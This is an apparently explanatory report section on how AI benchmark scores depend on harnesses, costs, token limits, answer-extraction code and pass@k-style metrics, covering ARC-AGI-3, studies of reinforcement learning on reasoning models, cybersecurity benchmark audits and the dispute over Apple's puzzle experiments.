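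Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each test once and calculates costs from public retail prices. These prices are easy to check, but a developer can cut them without changing the model. ARC Prize also warns that results for some effort levels may be missing because of timeouts, which are more common at higher levels. Gaps in a model's curve are therefore most likely at the high-compute end, where an evaluator would most like to see whether the score is still rising.

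Human work is also hard to price. For ARC-AGI-3, its newest benchmark, ARC Prize paid people $115 per 90-minute session before bonuses, or about $12.78 per game attempted. It also estimated that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents per game. The human cost is about 19,000 times higher when measured by pay than by energy.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. Its games are turn-based and come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. A model that needs more actions than the baseline scores lower. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained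 humans* reports that using fewer actions than the baseline earns no bonus, and that later levels carry more weight. The number of actions does not depend on a developer's prices, but it leaves out the computing a model uses to choose each action.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize initially tested every model on ARC-AGI-3 in the same simple harness, its word for a scaffold, and did not accept custom harnesses on the official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of engineers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on a game that was already known.

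In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the harness lowered its models' scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old messages instead of dropping them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

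OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to reason with their earlier reasoning still in context. Chollet partly accepted this point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered general settings open to all users fair, unlike harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported settings and costs.

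When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives Astra's score on the semi-private games and the cost of the whole run, to the nearest $100.

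| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

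Astra scored higher at no effort with retained reasoning than at maximum effort without retained reasoning. The effort setting hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness, where every score is close to the highest possible. The top score of 99.9% is the best of six single runs, and its lead of about one point over the score at maximum effort could be due to chance.

In the Standard harness, maximum effort was also the cheapest setting, whereas in the o3 test a higher score always cost more. ARC Prize does not give a reason, but a model that plans better may finish a game in fewer turns and so send the long record of the game to the server fewer times. Each of the 12 runs cost more than $10,000, the limit that ARC Prize's policy sets for a single semi-private run, and ARC Prize does not explain the exception.

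ARC Prize reports that the Provider Adapter harness used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster than the Standard harness. Those figures cover only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, so they leave out the games that were too hard for Astra in the Standard harness.

The Standard score is better for ranking models from different developers, because they all use the same interface. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do, because anyone building on OpenAI's service can turn on the same features. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

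Keeping the labels with the scores has already proved difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, and news coverage compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch story made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

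## The dispute over pass@k

ARC Prize did not explain how o3 chose one answer from as many as 1,024 samples. Researchers who only want to know whether a model can reach the right answer can avoid that choice by using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable without giving them new abilities. If that is right, much of what a reasoning model can do was already in its predecessor, and tests that allowed one attempt per question had missed it.

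### Pass@k, best-of-n and voting

Let p be the chance that a single answer to a problem is correct. The chance that k independent answers all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its problems. Nobody knows p exactly, so the evaluator samples n answers to each problem and counts the correct ones, c. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Yue and colleagues use an unbiased estimator instead:

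pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n include none of the correct ones. Suppose 2 of 128 answers are correct and k is 64. The chance that a draw misses both correct answers is 64/128 × 63/127, or 24.8%, so the estimate is 75.2%. The simpler method gives 63.5%. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

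Pass@k needs a grader who already knows the correct answer. A user who doesn't know it needs a rule for choosing among the model's answers, such as a majority vote. Another rule, best-of-n, scores each of n answers, often with another trained model, and picks the one with the highest score.

These rules can fail when pass@k is high. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Only 29% of the accepted answers will be correct. If the user picks one at random, more sampling cannot raise the success rate above 29%, even as pass@k approaches 100%. Hariri and colleagues explain that best-of-n can get worse as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scorer overrates.

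### The crossover

For their mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each base model on six benchmarks, ranging from school-level word problems to the AIME, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models had already had some instruction training. All models used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which moderately limit randomness, and most tests capped answers at 16,384 tokens. The base models got no worked examples in the prompt, although evaluators usually provide them.

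The trained models scored higher when each model gave one answer per problem, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

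Yue and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5-7B model themselves and tested it at several points during training. The table gives its results on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The claim that base models consistently score higher at large k is too strong even for this study. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, models trained with six different algorithms all scored above the base model's 96.2% at k = 256, although by 1.2 points at most. On the 821 competition problems, three of the six were also slightly ahead. The trained models were far ahead at k = 1 and roughly level at k = 256, with some falling behind.

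In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without reasoning. The base model then had a sound chain for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous one, and the trained model for four of six. The curves behaved the same way on programming problems, which are better evidence against luck because passing a full set of test cases by guessing is almost impossible.

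By contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k, so small models can gain abilities after their initial training. However, DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, and this result leaves open whether that training taught it anything new.

### A crossing with two problems

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. The base model solves each with probability 0.02. After training, the model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B.

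| k | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 50.0% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 92.5% | 50.0% |

The pass@k curves of the base and trained models cross between k = 34 and k = 35. The trained model is much better for a user who takes the first answer. Someone who can check answers automatically, such as a hacker who can see whether an attack worked, would do better with the base model and a few hundred attempts.

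The crossing does not show whether the base model's 2% on problem B comes from a sound method that it seldom tries or from lucky guesses. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the answer to a problem will get it at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a program that picked one at random would score 64% at k = 1,024, the largest k that Yue and colleagues used on that exam. They therefore filtered out guessable problems, and the base model still overtook the trained one on the 18 that remained.

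### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (June 2025) that lucky answers explain the crossover. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if its chain of thought is also correct. It uses the pass@k formula, but c is the number of correct answers with sound reasoning instead of the number of correct answers.

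There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as a judge. It checked each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if it passed at least one check, a majority of them, or all of them. They also checked some of the model's judgements on very hard problems by hand.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended. On MATH500 and another competition set, the benefit was less apparent because the base model quickly found sound solutions. On Minerva, the trained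 model did not improve on the base model. They attribute this to its reinforcement learning data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect training to favour sound reasoning. It relies on the training rule that compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while flawed ones do so 10% of the time. In a large group, the average advantage is then about +1.46 for a sound chain and −0.36 for a flawed one, so training makes sound chains more likely even though the reward depends only on the answer. This result requires sound reasoning to be more likely to reach the right answer, which they acknowledge may not always be true. If a shortcut reaches the right answer more reliably, the same rule makes the shortcut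 more likely.

At the largest values of k, CoT-Pass@K measures nearly the same thing as Yue and colleagues' manual check, which is whether the model produced at least one sound solution. The two groups got different results on the AIME. Yue and colleagues used human readers, who checked solutions to only a handful of AIME problems, from 7-billion-parameter models. Wen and colleagues covered far more solutions, but with a judge that makes mistakes. The judge learned from DeepSeek-R1, so it may be better at following the tidy reasoning of a trained model than the messier output of a base model, which would exaggerate the gap between them. It would help to have people mark a larger sample of solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

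### Counting only reliable answers

In *Beyond Pass@k* (October 2025), Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues kept the usual marking of final answers but changed the number of successes required. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples. On problems A and B, the base model's Cover@0.01 is 100% and the trained model's is 50%. At τ = 0.2, the base model's score falls to zero, while the trained model's stays at 50%.

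Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) equals 1 for every τ when k = 1, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.01. A large-k score therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model solves a problem in at least about 1% of attempts.

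Dragoi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a set of probability questions whose test answers take only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 100% within 8,192 attempts, but guessing randomly among those values would reach about 99% at k = 128. On a harder version of the questions, the base model did much better than the trained models at large k, and also on Cover@τ for τ below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

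Cover@τ also changes the ranking of training methods. The table gives scores on a test of calculus integration for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four versions that Dragoi and colleagues trained on other algebra tasks. GRPO is the group-comparison rule that DeepSeek used. PPO is an older algorithm, and the other two are variants of GRPO designed to keep the model exploring different solutions.

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
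|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 44.0% | 51.7% | 34.0% |

GRPO ranks first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but third on Cover@0.8, behind KL-Cov and PPO. The GRPO-Unlikeliness model scores lower than the starting model on all three measures, so reinforcement learning does not always improve even a model's reliability.

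The right threshold depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A high τ suits a product whose users cannot check the answers. In a test for dangerous abilities, Cover@0.2 could miss a real risk, because an attacker who can retry may need only one success in a hundred attempts. Like pass@k, Cover@τ ignores the reasoning, but an evaluator could combine it with a check like the one Wen and colleagues used.

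### Testing the crossings

Both sides of this argument accepted that the curves cross, and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether they do. Evaluators calculate pass@30 and pass@31 from the same sampled answers, so errors in one almost always appear in the other, and separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing. Yang instead calculated the difference between the two models' curves on the same problems and put a 95% confidence band around the entire difference curve. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

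Yang applied this test to nine publicly available trained models, four of which Yue and colleagues had used as important evidence. At the usual limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one model passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of models tested. This is weak evidence that the other crossings are illusory. With 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, the test would detect a small late loss only about a fifth of the time, if the loss were like the one estimated for ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. Adding problems helps much more than adding answers per problem. In one simulated case, the test detected the loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 answers to each, but 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and 512 answers to each, which is the same total number of answers.

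The token limit could also affect whether the pass@k curves crossed. On one set of 1,000 problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its answers, and its trained version, DeepScaleR, ran out in 12.2%. The curves did not cross at that limit. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but the crossing was statistically significant only at 32,000. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens for most of their tests, which may have hidden some of the base models' ability.

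Yang then ran a cleaner comparison, with 32,768 tokens per answer and 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR and ProRL, which share a base model, led that model by 8 and 11 points at k = 1, fell behind it somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, and were each about 2 points behind at k = 128. Neither of two 7-billion-parameter models showed a statistically supported loss.

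Training affected individual problems very unevenly. The base model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never, much like problems A and B. Of the 1,060 problems, 33 (3.1%) went from at least one success in 128 attempts to none, and the same was true for DeepScaleR. Excluding those problems eliminated both crossings. Yang's figures imply that ProRL solved about 11 problems, and DeepScaleR about 12, that the base model never solved in 128 attempts. The 2-point loss is therefore net of these gains.

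On the 33 lost problems, the trained models nearly always finished their answers, and more than half of those answers were the same wrong one. Yang tried to help ProRL solve nine of the problems by giving it the opening of a correct solution from the base model. Even after 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts. Lucky guesses by the base model cannot explain this result, because Yang had verified the solutions that the openings came from.

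In a controlled comparison, Yang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in five ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. The four versions trained with GRPO clearly beat the base model at k = 1 but fell below it at around k = 200. The fifth, trained to imitate written solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished with 24 more problems solved. Its gain at k = 1 was about half the 23 points gained by the one GRPO version whose figure Yang gives. The GRPO versions finished only 10 to 17 problems behind the base model, which is within the margin of error at that point, and only one of their crossings met Yang's standard. Their drop below the base model is probably real, but it is small compared with the 23-point gain at k = 1.

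### Longer training, tools and larger models

GRPO works poorly on problems that a model almost never solves. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average, and the group gives the model no signal about which answers were better. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will produce an all-wrong group of eight answers 85% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses large-sample pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then gives a little help on some of them, so that groups start to contain both right and wrong answers. Pass@256 improved more consistently than with plain reinforcement learning. The new ability came partly from the teacher, so the result supports Yue and colleagues' view of plain reinforcement learning more than it contradicts it.

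The earlier experiments may also have stopped too soon. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and its scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. A higher score can come from greater reliability alone, and ProRL's long training did not prevent a late loss on Yang's competition problems. Logic puzzles, which had the largest reported gain, are a better place to look for new abilities, but Yang did not test them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the old pattern again in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can solve, which is a strong claim to base on a difference of 3.4 points.

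Agents may gain more because they can collect information during an attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended pass@k to PASS@(k,T), where T is the number of times an agent may use its tools per attempt. An agent asked for the nationality of a film's director, for example, must first find out who the director is. If each attempt allows only one search, sampling more attempts doesn't provide the second search it needs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions with a search tool, then gave each model 64 attempts at each test question.

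| 100 questions of each type | Starting model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The reinforcement-trained model's lead over the starting model on dependent searches widened as k grew, the opposite of the crossover. But the four-question lead comes from five questions gained and one lost, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues describe the gained questions as ones the starting model cannot solve. However, a model with a 2% success rate would fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time, so training may have made rare successes common on some of the five.

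These results are hard to apply to the largest commercial models. Yue, Wen, Yang and their colleagues all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because reinforcement learning is expensive and they needed access to the model before and after training. OpenAI sells access to o3 but not to the base model behind it, so outsiders cannot plot pass@k for both. Researchers can use small open models to show that a training method sometimes makes a model lose solutions it used to find, and to work out why, but not to show that the method adds nothing at a larger scale.

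Scale also seems to matter. Yang's two 7-billion-parameter models avoided the late loss seen in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, although their training differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues note that DeepSeek's method of training directly from a base model, which worked for R1-Zero, worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, against 450 in Yue and colleagues' longest run, and a step on a much larger model is not the same amount of training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning could take a model past its base.

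## Test scripts that cut off or misread long reasoning

Yang found that one base model hit an 8,000-token limit in almost a third of its answers. Many benchmarks allow far fewer tokens. Their test code is designed for models that reply with a letter or a short phrase, so it may stop a model after a few tokens or at the first line break, then look for the answer in a fixed place. A reasoning model can go through this code without any visible error and receive a score that is a poor measure of its ability.

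### Two faults in cybersecurity benchmarks

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight public cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and 48,662 questions. They reconstructed how each benchmark's scores were produced, changed one setting at a time where they could, and found 15 kinds of fault.

One of the largest errors was in RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its code uses a line break as a stop sequence, so the model's output ends at the first one. This works for a model that answers "B" and then explains its choice. But Qwen3.6, a reasoning model from Alibaba, writes its reasoning first, and the first line break came before any answer. The software returned empty text, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five parts of the benchmark. Berriche and colleagues then let the model write until it finished, gave it enough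 tokens to complete its reasoning, and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer. The score rose to 85.9%.

SecEval, a set of 2,189 questions, allows five output tokens per answer, but the service through which the auditors used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. The test code saved the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D, and accidental matches produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. It might have scored higher with a larger limit, since 16 tokens leave almost no room for reasoning.

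Each fault affected only one of the ten models, which makes such faults easy to miss. When the other nine scores look plausible, readers may assume that the code works and the tenth model is weak. Comparing benchmarks would have raised suspicion here, because GPT-5.4 scored 96.0% and Qwen3.6 scored 92.2% on CyberMetric, another of the eight benchmarks. In both cases the questions still worked for the new models, and the repair mostly involved changing settings.

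Long reasoning and the prompt format both caused problems. CyberMetric's prompt asks for answers in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Four models other than Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly returned nothing, copied the X, or continued writing the instructions.

Berriche and colleagues also built a common harness that standardises prompts, limits and scoring wherever a benchmark's purpose allows. Under this harness, nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The two faults above do not seem to have contributed much to these shifts. GPT-5.4 kept the same rank on SecEval and Qwen3.6 rose only one place on RedSage-Bench, but they would probably have risen further from starting scores of 0.3% and 0.0%. The original rankings were probably calculated from runs in which those faults no longer occurred.

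The common harness uses GPT-5.4 to read and mark the answers, which is a weakness because GPT-5.4 is also one of the models under test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the other nine models' answers again and gave the same verdict 99.6% of the time, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the changes. The choice of scoring rules matters more, and Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that several of their choices have defensible alternatives.

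### Setting the limit and finding the answer

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of a token limit by giving Qwen3-8B the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set and varying only the maximum answer length.

| Token limit | Answers that reached the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
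| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the answers finished, but the score was 51.55%. So at least about 11% of the problems counted as solved even though the software had cut the answer off, presumably because the result had already appeared in the text.

In a separate run, Verma switched on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer. The reasoning used up the entire 256-token limit, and the average answer was zero tokens long. The model still scored 8.4%, probably because the scoring code picked up a number from the unfinished reasoning. A token limit that only lowers an ordinary model's score can therefore leave a reasoning model with no answer to mark.

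A higher token limit need not make answers much longer. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average answer grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. Seven final answers changed, and none went from wrong to right. He recommends raising the limit on a separate set of problems until almost no answers reach it and the score stops rising, then publishing the limit and the share of answers that reached it. The right limit depends on the task and the model. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, where 1,024 would be far too few.

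A test script can misread even a finished answer. Verma scored the same saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers with three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a marker that the prompt format calls for gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often selected an intermediate result. Longer reasoning usually contains more intermediate results, so a loose rule is especially risky for reasoning models.

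Berriche and colleagues found a larger gap in RedSage-Bench's own scoring code. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the correct letter and 80.0% when the response only had to begin with that letter.

Some evaluators compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A to D instead of reading a written answer. This prevents a reasoning model from reasoning first. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% on RedSage-Bench under this method and 85.9% when it wrote out an answer. The method doesn't disadvantage every model, since Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% under it and 45.7% when it wrote out an answer. Verma also found that the effect of probability scoring varied by model. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, an incompatible combination of prompt format and probability scoring lowered one Qwen model's score by 56 points, a Llama model's by 12.6 and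 a Mistral model's by 1.6.

### Unfinished runs as missing observations

When a limit stops a run, the evaluator learns that the model had not finished. Whether it would have reached the right answer remains unknown, so the run is a missing observation, which is different from a wrong answer. As with o3's unfinished high-effort runs, the evaluator can then only give a range for the score. If c of n answers are correct and m are missing, the score without the limit should lie between

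c/n and (c + m)/n

assuming that more room would not spoil any correct answer. In Verma's test, 3.0% of answers reached the 512-token limit, so the range was about 92% to 95%. The score at 1,024 tokens, 93.18%, fell inside it.

Leaving missing answers out of the calculation can be even worse than counting them as wrong. In one task from CTI-Bench, another benchmark in the audit, the model must name the type of weakness behind each of 1,000 software vulnerabilities. Gemma-4 gave a readable answer for only two, and both were correct. The benchmark's code excluded the other 998 and reported 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. With the common harness, which allowed Gemma-4 to answer properly, Berriche and colleagues measured 70.9%. Neither way of handling the missing answers gave an accurate score, so the test had to be run again.

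Counting an unfinished run as a failure is sometimes right. If the question is whether a model can solve a problem within 100,000 tokens, a run that needs more has failed. But it would be a mistake to report that the model cannot solve the problem without mentioning the token limit.

### Apple's puzzles

Much of a public dispute in 2025 was about this mistake. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

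- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
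- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds dropped to zero as the puzzles got harder still. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. On River Crossing, they mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

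Two further results led Apple's researchers to suspect a fundamental limit. Near the point of failure, the models wrote less reasoning even though they had tokens left, and putting a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The second result is good evidence of a limit on Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm dictates each move. It is weaker evidence on Checker Jumping, where the algorithm was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

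### What the critics got right

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment he credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, as it did in Apple's larger puzzles. Even a model that correctly recognised these puzzles as impossible would have scored zero on them.

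His second objection was that some answers were too long for the token limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the full list needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. A perfect solver would have failed there too. The limit does not explain why the models failed at 8 disks, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens. In his first version, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks because he assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move. He corrected this when readers objected, and accepted that the collapse came well before the token limit.

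He then suggested that the models chose to stop early. When someone else had tried to repeat the test, a model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may account for some of the failures, but the revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper gives strong evidence against it as a full explanation. With 10 disks, which takes 1,023 moves, the first mistake typically came within the first 100 or so. Stopping early would leave a list incomplete, but it would not explain an illegal move a tenth of the way through.

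Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy. He ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Writing a program is also a different test from listing the moves, because programs for Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and a model may remember one. Still, the result shows that the models knew the method, so when they failed on long lists, they probably failed to carry it out.

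Apple's revised paper removed the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 disks and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. In their answer to critics, Apple's researchers say that larger River Crossing puzzles need a bigger boat and are less suitable as a test of planning. This understates the fault, because the removed River Crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. The researchers are right, however, that the failures at three pairs do not depend on the impossible puzzles.

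### Which failures survived

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the two disputed tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each set-up. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. No single answer came near a token limit, but the success rate still dropped markedly from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks onwards and often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

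The River Crossing results were different. On solvable puzzles, Gemini handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four. These puzzles are easy for their size, because two pairs can cross and one can return, repeatedly, until everyone is across in 197 trips. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested had mostly failed. The early River Crossing failures were therefore real, but they showed the limits of particular models, not of reasoning models in general.

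The Tower of Hanoi failures remained after every correction. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same collapse when models had to give the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. It attributes the collapse to small random errors that accumulate. Suppose a model makes errors at a constant rate per move and solves the 5-disk puzzle 90% of the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the chance of getting every move right. The model would then solve 8 disks 42% of the time, 9 disks 18% and 10 disks 3%. An evaluator would see a collapse even though the model's error rate per move had not changed.

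Some of Apple's evidence does not fit a constant error rate. Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it failed at 8 disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with sampling. Randomness in choosing words is therefore not the main cause of the failures, although a model can make small errors without it. Apple's results still show that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long exact procedure by writing out each step. That is not enough to support Apple's broader claim about fundamental barriers to reasoning, since people also make slips in long calculations they understand.

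Later experiments were designed to avoid these disputes. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and stops at 8 disks to avoid token limits. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and requires it to write each move and the resulting position, so a grader can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces' positions.

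## Cyber evaluations with budgets of 50 to 100 million tokens

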